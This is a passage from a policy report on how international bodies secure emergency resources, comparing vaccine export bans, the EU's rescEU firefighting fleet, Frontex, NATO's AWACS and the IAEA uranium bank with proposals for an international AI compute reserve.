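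The Pandemic Agreement does little to stop governments from imposing emergency trade measures. Its parties recognise the importance of keeping such measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", but they do not promise to avoid them. The agreement also denies WHO any authority to direct a government's laws or policies. The annex must help vaccine makers to export, but according to the South Centre's *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), the draft that negotiators discussed early in 2026 would not have obliged governments to make companies sign contracts or to enforce those contracts.

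A stronger annex would bind the host government directly. The government could promise, before any pandemic, to exempt WHO's share from export controls while remaining free to restrict the rest. This promise would be easier to keep because the share is modest. If a host can keep 80 per cent of a plant's output, seizing the other 20 per cent gives it only a quarter more doses. COVAX's order from the Serum Institute was far larger relative to the plant's capacity, so India had much more to gain from stopping it. A host could still break its promise, but other parties could then hold it responsible, whereas India was not a party to COVAX's contract and faced little penalty for overriding it.

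Spreading production across countries would reduce the damage from any one export ban. The Independent Panel's *Regional Self Reliance Pandemic Readiness* (2025) calls for a more balanced distribution of manufacturing across regions. COVAX had counted on one Indian company for nearly a billion doses, about half of its goal of two billion. If five plants in five countries had shared its orders equally, losing one would have cut its supply by 20 per cent. But the extra plants need customers between pandemics, and a wave of infection that strikes all five countries could lead their governments to ban exports at the same time.

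WHO cannot avoid the problem by storing doses abroad in advance, because nobody can make a vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared. But it can limit the loss by moving its share out of the producing country every week. By the time Devex reported on India's restrictions, COVAX had delivered 54 million doses to 121 countries, and an export ban could no longer affect those doses.

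## Assets the institution owns or commands itself

COVAX had contracts and money, but its vaccine was in an Indian factory and the Indian government blocked its export. An international body can try to avoid this by buying the resource itself, or by paying for it on condition that the body decides where it goes. Its members then no longer choose in each crisis whether to lend. But they may still supply the crews, the storage site or the right of passage, and a dispute over any of these can delay the use of a resource that the body formally controls.

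### Firefighting aircraft on loan

Since 2001, a European country facing a disaster has been able to ask for help through the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which passes requests on to the other members. In 2013, the EU added a voluntary pool of aircraft, teams and equipment that governments list in advance as a standby pledge. Under the pool's rules, the government that registered an aircraft takes the "ultimate decision" on sending it (European Union, 2019). It can refuse because of an emergency at home, and can recall an aircraft it has already sent.

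The pool ran short in 2017, when fires burned more than a million hectares. The European Parliament's *Union Civil Protection Mechanism* (2017), a summary of the European Commission's reform plans, reports that countries had asked for help with forest fires 17 times that year and received it in 10 cases. Some of the help came too slowly. Many governments were fighting their own fires, and the EU paid only part of the transport costs of those that did lend. The Brussels Times' *EU response to fight wildfires in Portugal arrived too late* reports that when help for Portugal arrived late under the voluntary system, an EU official pointed out that the mechanism was "not binding".

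### What rescEU changed

The Commission proposed a separate reserve, rescEU, under EU command and control. The law that followed in March 2019, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2019/420* (2019), was more limited. Member states buy, rent or lease the aircraft, mostly with EU money, and keep them in their own countries, but the Commission decides where to send them.

| | Voluntary pool | rescEU |
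|---|---|---|
| Who owns or leases the aircraft | The member state | The member state, with EU funding |
| Who decides on deployment | The member state | The Commission, in close coordination with the host and the country asking for help |
| Grounds for refusal | An emergency at home, force majeure or, exceptionally, other serious reasons | None listed for deployments inside the EU |
| Use at home | At any time | Only when the EU does not need the aircraft |
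| EU share of operating costs inside the EU | Up to 75% | 75% |

A government can refuse to send its personnel outside the EU only if it has broken off diplomatic relations with the country asking for help, or if armed conflict or a similar danger would prevent it from fulfilling its duty of care to the crew. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/704* (2025) requires it to give its reasons immediately.

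Under the same rules, when two countries want the same aircraft, the Commission must weigh factors including the danger to life, the threat to critical infrastructure and the risk that the fire will spread. It also considers the risk of fire in the host country, so it may leave an aircraft where it is. The host government can argue for keeping the aircraft on those grounds, but it no longer makes the final decision. The other governments don't vote on the decision either, though they must vote before an EU battlegroup can deploy.

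The reserve is for emergencies that national forces and the voluntary pool cannot handle. The European Court of Auditors' *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (2026) describes deployment as obligatory once those sources have run out. Much of the EU fleet consists of national aircraft that the Commission pays governments to make available from mid-June to the end of October. These aircraft are included in this section because the Commission commands them, although the EU does not own them.

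### Requests and responses from 2019 to 2026

The fleet began in 2019 with seven airplanes from four countries and six Swedish helicopters (PreventionWeb, 2019). It had 12 airplanes and one helicopter by 2022 (European Commission, *Forest fires*, 2022), and 22 airplanes and five helicopters by summer 2026.

The auditors counted 225 requests for assistance between 2022 and 2024. The EU turned down 18 of them, or 8 per cent. Thirteen came from countries outside the mechanism, which rescEU may help only if the disaster significantly affects EU members or their citizens. Only four came from EU members. In some cases the aircraft were already at other fires, and in others the stockpile did not yet contain what the country wanted, such as mpox vaccine.

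The figures of 59 and 92 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first covers forest fires in one very bad year and the second covers emergencies of every kind over three years. The 2019 law also made lending from the voluntary pool more attractive, because the EU now pays up to 75 per cent of operating costs. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without rescEU.

The evidence on speed is more convincing. The auditors examined six firefighting deployments, and the aircraft left within the legal limit in all six. The limit is three hours for a rapid response and 24 hours otherwise. In September 2024, Portugal asked for help a day after several large fires began, and the EU mobilised eight aircraft from France, Spain and Italy. Six of them belonged to rescEU, whereas in 2017 each of those governments could have refused to send any.

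An institution can still make ordinary mistakes with assets it commands. The auditors also looked at three deliveries of generators needed because of the war in Ukraine. All three missed the 12-hour deadline because the Commission did not have all the delivery details. In one case, a clerk had registered the stock wrongly, so the first shipment contained 97 of the 100 generators requested. The other three generators left two weeks later.

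The 2025 season was harder. Eleven countries asked for firefighting help 18 times in total, and Spain asked for the first time. The European Commission's *European firefighting solidarity in the face of unprecedented wildfires* (2025) lists 11 countries that received aircraft or crews, so apparently every country that asked received some help. The list does not show whether they received as much as they wanted, and it includes aircraft from the voluntary pool.

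In July 2026, Portugal, France and Spain all needed help fighting fires within a few weeks. Antena 3's *Cea mai mare intervenție anti-incendii din istoria UE* (2026) reports that Portugal received three rescEU aircraft from Italy and Spain, and France received four from Sweden and Cyprus. As the fires grew, France's total rose to seven airplanes and four helicopters, while Spain received six airplanes. Five Canadian aircraft also went to France and Spain, according to Antena 3's *Avioane, sateliți și pompieri mutați dintr-o țară în alta* (2026). By the end of the month, the EU was warning that the fires had pushed its response systems to the limit (Euronews' *'Out of capacity'* (2026)).

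The Brussels Times' *Wildfires in Europe* (2026) reports that France and Spain received the support they requested. But the episode exposed a weakness that no change of command can remove, which is that several countries can need the airplanes at once. In the fleet list in the European Commission's *EU deploys largest ever wildfire response for 2026 summer* (2026), France, Spain and Portugal host 8 of the 22 airplanes, and only the two in Sweden are far from the Mediterranean fire zone. A heatwave across southern Europe therefore raises demand for the fleet and gives most of its hosts a reason to keep their aircraft at home. The Commission can overrule the hosts, but it still has only 22 airplanes to divide among the fires.

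### Frontex and its own border guards

Frontex, the EU's border agency, now employs its own officers, but when it began work in 2005 it had no border guards and relied on those whom governments agreed to lend. About a million people reached Europe by sea in 2015. In October of that year, Frontex asked for 775 extra guards, and governments offered far fewer.

A 2016 law turned the standby pledge into an obligation by requiring governments to keep a reserve of at least 1,500 guards on call, with a fixed number from each country. Germany had to provide 225 and France 170. A government facing an exceptional situation at home could opt out of an ordinary Frontex deployment, but not out of the reserve.

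Frontex used the arrangement in March 2020, after Turkey announced that it would no longer stop migrants from heading for Greece. A hundred officers from 22 countries started work at the Greek land border within two weeks of the Greek request. They were only 7 per cent of the 1,500 officers in the reserve, so the deployment is weak evidence of how governments would have answered a call for all of them.

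By then a 2019 EU law had created a standing corps, which is due to reach 10,000 officers in 2027. Frontex is to employ 3,000 of them directly. Governments will second another 1,500 for two years at a time and provide 5,500 for up to four months a year. The first officers in Frontex's own uniform began work in 2021. They can carry weapons and check passports if the host country authorises it.

The headline number overstates the size of the force. If 5,500 officers each serve four months a year, they do the work of about 1,833 full-time officers. The whole corps would therefore equal about 6,300 full-time officers, with Frontex employing a little under half. A government that withheld its short-term officers would do much less damage than in 2015, but the loss would still be noticeable.

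Recruitment appears to be behind schedule. The law's timetable called for 8,000 officers in 2025, or about 4,700 working all year by the same calculation. Frontex usually reported 3,000 to 4,000 officers on operations at any one time that year. Some of the difference may be officers in training or on leave. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, nevertheless wants to expand the corps to 30,000.

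Employing its own guards has solved Frontex's supply problem, but the agency still normally needs the consent of the host country, whose instructions the guards follow. EU governments can jointly order an intervention if one member's failure to control its border endangers the whole passport-free area, but they have never done so, and the guards would still need local cooperation. Frontex also has to answer for what happens at the border. Its director resigned in 2022 after EU anti-fraud investigators examined how the agency had handled reports that Greek authorities were illegally pushing migrants back.

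### NATO's radar aircraft

NATO's AWACS planes carry radar that can track aircraft hundreds of kilometres away. A group of members jointly bought 18 of them in the 1980s, and 14 remain in service at Geilenkirchen in Germany. No single government can withdraw them. But the North Atlantic Council, on which every member sits, must approve any mission by consensus, and the crews are soldiers posted to the force by their national governments.

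The arrangement worked well after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NATO sent AWACS aircraft, with 830 crew members from 13 countries, to patrol American skies from October 2001 to May 2002. Members had just invoked their mutual defence clause, and the flights were not particularly dangerous.

In March 2011, Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. Germany did not block NATO's decision to act, but as NATO took on the operation, the German government withdrew its personnel from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean. Germans made up roughly a third of the crews.

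The loss was more awkward than that fraction suggests, because the crews mixed nationalities. An AWACS aircraft carries about 16 people. If NATO had assigned them at random from a force that was one-third German, the chance that a crew had no Germans would have been (2/3)¹⁶, or about 0.15 per cent. Commanders actually choose crews by speciality, but they would still have had to rearrange almost all of them.

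NATO kept the aircraft flying with personnel from other members. Germany also helped indirectly. Within days, its parliament approved up to 300 personnel for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, a mission it had previously stayed out of, which freed other countries' crews for Libya. Because the aircraft were jointly owned, NATO only had to replace the German personnel. If the aircraft had belonged to Germany, they would probably have stayed on the ground.

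German law makes such withdrawals more likely. In 2008, Germany's constitutional court ruled that, although NATO owned the AWACS aircraft, the government should have obtained parliament's consent before German crew members flew in them over Turkey during the Iraq crisis of 2003.

The owners also have to agree again when the equipment wears out. In 2023, NATO chose six new American-built aircraft to begin replacing the fleet. The United States then left the programme, and in November 2025 the remaining partners dropped the purchase.

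A separate group of twelve countries avoids some of these arguments by dividing flying hours in advance. They share three large C-17 transport aircraft at Pápa in Hungary, and each has bought a number of hours that it can use for national, NATO, EU or UN missions. Each country therefore has dependable access to transport, but NATO, the EU and the UN have no right to call for it.

### A uranium bank in Kazakhstan

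The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a stock of low-enriched uranium, which is used to make fuel for most nuclear power stations. The stock is meant to reassure countries that buy fuel abroad. A government that fears its supply will be cut off for political reasons has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also produce uranium for bombs.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments provided another $100 million. The United States gave almost $50 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each, Norway gave $5 million, and Kazakhstan gave a small sum. The total of about $150 million was meant to buy the uranium and run the bank for 20 years, or about $7.5 million a year.

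The bank was fully stocked 13 years after the offer. The IAEA's board approved it in December 2010, and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in 2015. The building opened in 2017 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, and the uranium arrived in late 2019.

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its fuel supply and it cannot get more from the market or another government. It must also have accepted IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. There must be no finding that any of this material is missing, and no inspection dispute pending before the board. If the agency's director general finds that the country qualifies, the country pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to restock. No member has to give up anything at that point, and none can veto the sale.

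The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 61 tonnes of uranium. A large reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of uranium a year, so the bank could supply one for about three years, but it could not replace a major supplier to many countries at once. The buyer would also need a company to turn the material into fuel rods for its type of reactor, and only a few companies can do this.

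No country is known to have asked for any of the uranium. Because of this, the delivery rate is undefined, as it is for callable capital, but much less is in doubt, since members have already paid and inspectors can count the cylinders. Shipping the uranium out of Kazakhstan is untested. The country has no direct access to the open ocean, and the main routes out run through Russia and China. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in 2015 and arranged a second route through China. A country that needed the bank because Russia had cut off its fuel could not count on Russian railways to deliver the replacement.

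Kazakhstan itself has little reason to hold the uranium back. It is the world's largest producer of natural uranium and has no working nuclear power station, so it would not compete with the buyer for fuel. It also benefits from its reputation as a reliable supplier. In the delivery rule, C is low for Kazakhstan, but it was very high for India when COVAX was waiting for vaccine from there.

### Cost, idle equipment and control

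Owning or commanding a resource is expensive. The EU allocated €2.9 billion to rescEU for 2021–2027, of which about €2 billion came from a temporary pandemic recovery fund. The European Court of Auditors found that most of the projects it sampled had no plan to maintain their stocks after that money ran out in September 2026. One stockpile of medical and chemical-protection supplies needed at least €10 million for storage alone, or up to €68 million if the host also replaced perishable items. The Commission has since extended the projects to the end of 2028, but by March 2026 it had not found the money for maintenance.

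Supporters can reply that sharing saves money overall. Suppose ten countries each need one extra firefighting aircraft in one summer out of ten. If they buy separately, they need ten. If their bad summers are independent, a shared fleet of three is enough 98.7 per cent of the time. But if one heatwave causes fires in all ten countries, seven of them get nothing. The saving is therefore largest for emergencies that strike one country at a time, but in July 2026 several countries were struck at once.

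An institution also cannot buy equipment that nobody makes. EU experts agreed that southern Europe needed 12 new amphibious aircraft, but the manufacturer had closed its production line and wanted at least 20 orders to reopen it. Negotiations took more than two years. The country in the auditors' sample signed its contract in 2024 and expects its aircraft in 2029 and 2030, more than a decade after the fires that led to rescEU. An institution that wants its own equipment may have to borrow equipment for years first, as the EU has done with its seasonal leases.

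Critics also object to paying for equipment that sits idle. The EU has a reasonable answer for aircraft, since hosts can use them at their own expense when no other country needs them. Hosts can also donate supplies close to expiry if the Commission agrees. The uranium bank has no second use, but uranium keeps for decades and costs little to store. Idleness is a more serious problem for equipment that loses value quickly.

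The objection that governments lose national control is harder to answer, and governments have mostly responded by limiting how much they give up. They rejected a fully EU-run firefighting reserve, kept the consensus rule for AWACS and left Frontex's officers under the host country's instructions. Their parliaments have a good argument for keeping control where lives are at stake. When Germany withdrew its AWACS crews in 2011, it stayed out of a war it opposed without stopping the others, which was arguably better than a German veto or German crews flying against their government's will.

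Every asset has to be kept somewhere, so the institution also depends on a host country. This can cause problems even without a political dispute, as it did with the generators. EU anti-fraud investigators found inflated prices and unfair contracts in the purchase of the generators, and recommended recovering €91 million of the €114 million grant that funded it. National investigations then made the generators still in the warehouses unavailable, although the EU had paid for them. A good host agreement can prevent some of this by putting the institution's property beyond the reach of local courts, and spreading stocks over several countries limits the damage from any one of them. The best protection is probably a host that does not want the resource for itself. Kazakhstan is such a host for reactor fuel, but few countries could be one for a computing cluster owned by the institution.

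## Computing power promised so far

No international body is known to have called on promised computing power in a crisis. The closest evidence comes from promises made within one country, the EU or a single company, and most of it is recent.

### Machines lent during the Covid-19 pandemic

On 17 March 2020, IBM suggested to the White House that supercomputer owners let Covid-19 researchers use their machines for free. President Trump announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 22 March. The first project had started by 26 March, according to *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an account by some of the organisers.

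The founding members of the COVID-19 HPC Consortium included IBM, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NASA, the US Department of Energy and two universities. Together they gave access to machines with more than 300 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Within several months, the consortium had 43 members, some in Europe, Japan and South Korea, and more than 600 petaflops. Thomas (2021) reports in *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year* that it was serving scientists in 17 countries by its first anniversary.

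The consortium lent computers case by case. Researchers submitted proposals, and a panel of scientists judged whether each one was feasible and likely to help. A committee that included people from the lending organisations then looked for a suitable computer. Its owner still had to admit the researcher under its own rules, which usually took a day or two. Members had signed no contract with one another and had only agreed to a short statement that they would offer machines and expertise at no charge and at their own risk.

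The 600 petaflops is the total capacity of the machines that members opened up, not the amount they lent. If a centre with a 100-petaflop machine lends 5 per cent of its time for a year, researchers get the use of 5 petaflops on average. The consortium had no time to connect its members' machines to a shared accounting system, so it lacked good figures on how much computing they delivered. It reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported just over 115 projects.

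The results were uneven. Researchers at the University of Tennessee identified three approved drugs that made the live virus less infectious, and two of the compounds they found went into clinical trials. A team at Duke University simulated airflow so that doctors could split one ventilator between patients with different lungs. But the projects closest to patients were less successful. Their teams often had little experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data and had weak links to hospitals. Because the consortium had no formal agreements, it could accept only work that researchers would publish openly, which limited its help to companies developing treatments. An institution that gets its promised machines on time still needs data and trained people to use them.

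Under the delivery rule, B was high because the pandemic threatened every lender's own country and the lenders would also benefit from published results. C was lower than for vaccines because an owner gets its computer back when the project ends. Other scientists also bore part of the burden. The later US plan for a permanent reserve acknowledges that switching to Covid-19 research delayed other projects and overloaded the staff who ran the machines.

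### The US plan for a standing reserve

The consortium's organisers wanted a permanent successor. In October 2021, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing, published the plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve. A small programme office would recruit the owners of machines, negotiate agreements with them in advance and hold at least one exercise a year. It would also write the criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve. A separate federal body would approve each activation.

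Under the plan, the government would pay some centres to install extra capacity, which they could use for their ordinary work until a crisis came. In return, they would hand over much more capacity during the crisis than the government had paid for. Suppose a centre has 100 units of capacity and the government pays for another 20. In normal times, the centre's usual users have all 120. In an emergency, the centre gives 60 to the reserve and its usual users keep 60, rather than the 40 they would have kept without the extra capacity. Other owners could volunteer part of their machines, as they had in 2020.

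NITRD estimated that the program office and a shared software platform would each cost $2 million a year. It also estimated, from similar schemes at government agencies, that the extra capacity would cost 20 per cent of what an agency invests in computing. An agency that invests $500 million a year would therefore spend another $100 million, far more than the office and platform would cost together.

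Before drafting the plan, the government asked for comments and received seven replies. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer maker, warned that a disaster might disrupt the reserve's own machines. An earthquake or a cyberattack could do this, and extra promises from owners in the same region would offer little protection.

Three years later, the reserve was still not operating. In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, met to discuss two imagined disasters, a leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Cohen and Patel (2024) reported in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* that the experts had no agreed view of how severe a disaster should be before the government activated the reserve. The participants also had not settled whether the reserve should help with urgent decisions, such as planning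 evacuation routes, or only with research.

The participants expected technical problems to be manageable, but saw legal authority as a major obstacle. Getting permission for one agency to share its resources with another can take months, and may require a presidential order or a new law. Some agencies must also publish their data while others must keep theirs private, which makes it hard for them to work together.

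There is no public sign that the reserve has begun work. The last activity that NITRD lists for its pilot office is a workshop in March 2025. The SCI Institute, a research centre at the University of Utah that hosts the workshop's web page, still says the reserve "will provide compute resources".

The consortium took a week to set up, but the permanent reserve that was to succeed it is still unfinished after five years. The emergency explains part of the difference, because officials put other work aside in March 2020. The consortium also avoided the hardest questions by relying on volunteers and accepting only open research. The reserve's planners had to decide who could be made to give up machines and under what law, at a time when nobody urgently needed an answer. All the agencies involved belonged to one government, while an international reserve would raise the same questions in every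 contributing country.

### How EuroHPC divides its machines

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a partnership between the EU, national governments and private members. It buys supercomputers and places them in EU countries, where local centres run them. The 2021 EU regulation that governs EuroHPC divides the time on each machine according to who paid for it. On the largest machines, the EU can pay up to half the cost and get up to half the time. On mid-range machines, the limit for both is 35 per cent. The host country, or the group of countries that shares the hosting, gets the rest of the time.

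If a large machine costs €300 million over its lifetime and the EU pays €120 million, the EU controls 40 per cent of the machine's time, equivalent to about 3,500 hours a year on the whole machine. The host signs an agreement setting the terms of the EU's access, and the EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes about it. This makes the EU's share the only promise of computing power in this section that is both binding and paid for.

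EuroHPC normally gives out this computing time through open calls. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply, experts review the applications, and successful applicants pay nothing, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

In April 2021, EuroHPC JU (2021) presented a policy under which its governing board could grant "a small percentage of access time" without a call in a crisis. The regulation that followed in July made granting access a duty when the EU asks for it. EuroHPC's executive director "shall grant direct access" for emergencies, for crucial health or climate services, or for the EU's security and defence. The host government has no separate vote on the request.

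But the regulation does not set aside any machine time for this purpose. It specifies no percentage or deadline and leaves the conditions to the governing board. The machines otherwise run ordinary research, so an emergency user takes time that others expected to have. The *Urgent Computing Policy recommendations whitepaper*, published in April 2024 by the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center in Poland, proposes a procedure for urgent access to Europe's largest machines and a way to pay for it. Its publication suggests that the practical details were still unsettled three years after the regulation.

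International organisations have a weaker claim to computing time on EuroHPC machines. The governing board can grant them time "in duly justified cases", after considering the EU's own interests. The World Health Organization could therefore request time during an outbreak, but it has no right to it.

### Advance orders for Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU now wants much larger facilities. On 30 July 2026, the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres for training and running large AI models. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission expects up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Start-ups, companies, researchers and government agencies would use the data centres.

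By then, 18 of the EU's 27 governments had promised about €3 billion in total. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a Politico article, gives many of the individual amounts.

| Government | Promise | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Germany | €1 billion | A larger site, including €800 million for infrastructure |
| Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain | €200 million each | A larger site |
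| Czechia, Denmark, France and Poland | €100 million each | A smaller site |
| Sweden | €50 million | A smaller centre linked to a main site elsewhere |
| Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania | €36 million together | Poland's bid |
| Ireland | €10 million | A site in France |

Most of these promises are advance orders. A government agrees to buy computing power from a gigafactory, and its purchases must at least match the EU's contribution. The guaranteed sales are meant to reassure private investors, who must supply about two-thirds of the money. Governments start paying only when a site is ready to operate. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites may take another 18 months to build, so many governments will not pay anything until 2028. They will then spread the payments over five years, so a promise of €100 million comes to €20 million a year.

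Some of this money may never fall due. Five governments have offered money for a larger site, but the plan has room for only three. Unless some of them bid together, at least two will have no site to fund.

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) counts only about €1 billion of the €30 billion as committed when bidding opened. Stan also points out that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but if the US government restricted exports, Europe could have the money and the buildings without the chips. COVAX had a similar problem when India blocked vaccine exports.

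The Netherlands is one of the nine governments that promised nothing. In a March 2026 letter, it explained that its budget had no room for the financial obligations. It also preferred to expand AI computing flexibly, without committing to a large advance reservation. IO+'s *Netherlands says no to AI gigafactory, and that's a problem* (2026) reports that ministers regard gigafactories mainly as a task for the market and refused to give the required 17 per cent guarantee. Officials also cited the overloaded Dutch power grid and a lack of space. The country is instead getting a smaller centre in Groningen, with a €200 million budget partly funded by the EU.

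The shortage of money is not a fully convincing reason to refuse, since payments would be spread over years and refusing costs the Netherlands hundreds of millions of euros in EU support. The objection to a long reservation is stronger, because a government that signs in 2026 would be buying computing power until about 2033 without knowing how much it will need or how far prices will have fallen. A government asked to pay for an international reserve could make the same objection, and would have less to gain because its own companies and universities might not be the main users.

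### Company credits for the Genesis Mission

In October 2026, eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in credits and tools to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. They did not say over what period they would deliver them, so the yearly amount is unknown.

The amount of computing the promise would provide is also unclear. The total combines software with computing credits, which let the holder use a company's machines up to a set dollar value. Suppose a firm gives $100 million in credits and charges $4 for an hour on one chip. The credits buy 25 million hours, or about 2,850 chips running all year. If other customers have negotiated a price of $2, they would pay $50 million for the same hours, so the credits are worth half the announced sum.

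A credit does not necessarily reserve a chip either. If paying customers have filled the data centre, the credit holder may have to wait, as COVAX did behind countries that had ordered vaccine earlier. A delay of a few weeks may not matter much for ordinary research, but for an institution responding to an emergency, a guaranteed number of chips within a fixed number of hours would be more useful than a larger credit without that guarantee.

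### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

The best-known promise of computing power is one a company made to its own staff. In July 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a "Superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI announced that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

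The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Fortune magazine reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team had never come close to receiving 20 per cent. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, were anonymous and may have been disappointed with the company, but Leike's remark supports their account.

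Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Altman then wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators that it had never intended the promise for one team alone.

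The original wording makes the dispute hard to settle. It leaves unclear whether the 20 per cent was due every year or once over the four years. "To date" suggests a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but Altman's later statement could also mean a share of its growing total. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and 1,000 in the fourth.

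| Reading of the promise | Units due in the first year | Units due in the fourth year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 per cent of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 |
| 20 per cent of one year's 2023 capacity, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 |
| The same total, all delivered at the end | 0 | 20 |
| 20 per cent of whatever capacity OpenAI has that year | 20 | 200 |

If the whole amount was due at the end of the four years, in July 2027, OpenAI could have given the team nothing before disbanding it and still not have broken its promise. Under the last reading, OpenAI would provide far more computing, but "safety efforts" is a broad category that could include tests OpenAI needed to run anyway before selling a product. In that case, the promise would change little. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would let outsiders check any of these readings.

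The team apparently did not get the computing power it thought OpenAI had promised. OpenAI already had the chips, so supply was not the problem. But it also wanted them for its customers and its next model, and demand from both was growing quickly. The penalty for refusing, P, was small because the team had no contract to enforce and its members could do little except complain or resign.

An international institution could do better by signing a contract that fixes the number of chips, the dates and the right to inspect the company's records. But it would have no insider like Sutskever to argue its case when the company decided how to divide its machines. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and even a team he helped lead reportedly could not get the chips it asked for.

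### Promises to the United Nations and other international bodies

The UN has so far discussed money for computing power more than computing power itself. In 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he proposed a $3 billion fund to help pay for training, data and affordable computing power in those countries.

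The $3 billion is a target, not a pledged sum, and it is unclear whether anyone has paid into the fund. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions from governments and companies, as the replenishments of health funds do, and most large donors are cutting their aid.

Even the full $3 billion would buy a modest amount of computing by current standards. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) converts €10 billion into $11.4 billion, which makes the fund worth about €2.6 billion. The EU expects its seven gigafactories to cost an average of €4.3 billion each, so the fund could pay for about three-fifths of one site if it spent nothing on training or data. The fund could still make a large difference to researchers who now have almost no access to AI chips, but it is meant for steady development work and would not provide a reserve for emergencies.

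China proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025, and its members founded it in July 2026. One of its aims is to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. It is unclear whether any government or company has promised the organization a definite amount of computing power.

International bodies can own supercomputers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which its member states fund, has one in Bologna. But it needs the machine every day for forecasts and research, so the machine is not a reserve that other institutions can call on.

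As of late 2026, no worldwide body is publicly known to have a binding reserve of computing power. EuroHPC's emergency rule comes closest, but only the EU can invoke it and it guarantees no particular amount. If the World Health Organization needed supercomputers for an outbreak, it would have to ask their owners, much as IBM and the White House did in March 2020.

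## Forms a compute reserve could take

An international body that needed thousands of chips tomorrow would have to rent them or ask for them. A compute reserve would give it a claim to chips, agreed in advance. Whether that claim would be worth its cost depends on what the body wants to do with the chips and who could stop it.

### What a reserve could be for

The most familiar use of a compute reserve is testing new AI models. Government institutes check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects such tests to require controlled access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers usually plan a release well ahead, so testers can book machines and rarely need an emergency reserve.

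Reproducing an incident is more urgent. If an AI system causes serious damage, investigators may want to run the same model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, to find out what caused it. Other customers may still be using that model, so a delay could mean more damage.

A reserve could also support safety research during a pause in AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt, possibly lasting decades, to training more powerful AI. The treaty would allow exceptions for safety evaluations and let people keep using existing models. A halt would free the chips that companies now use for training, but the companies could rent them out, so safety researchers might still need a guaranteed share. That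 share would need to last for years rather than be available at a few hours' notice.

Researchers in poorer countries also need regular access rather than emergency access. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a "1% AI" scheme to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. These researchers could use a reserve in normal times and give it up in an emergency. This would keep the chips in use, but the users with the fewest alternatives would lose access during emergencies elsewhere.

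Investigating incidents is therefore the clearest reason to hold chips ready. Investigators would need a copy of the model that failed, because even a large reserve could not quickly train another one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take the following times:

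| Training run | Calculations | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored | 10²² | 17 minutes |
| Largest that the draft treaty would normally allow | 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 23 days |
| A run at the level where some governments began to require extra scrutiny | 10²⁶ | 117 days |

Newer chips would be faster, but 10,000 chips rarely work together as efficiently as 16. A reserve of 10,000 chips could retrain a modest model over a weekend but would take months to retrain a leading one.

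### How compute differs from troops, money and oil

Unlike oil, computing time cannot be stored for later use. An institution can keep chips in reserve, but any hour they sit idle is lost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes the related point that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled". The institution must therefore either pay for idle machines or find users who will give them up when it needs them.

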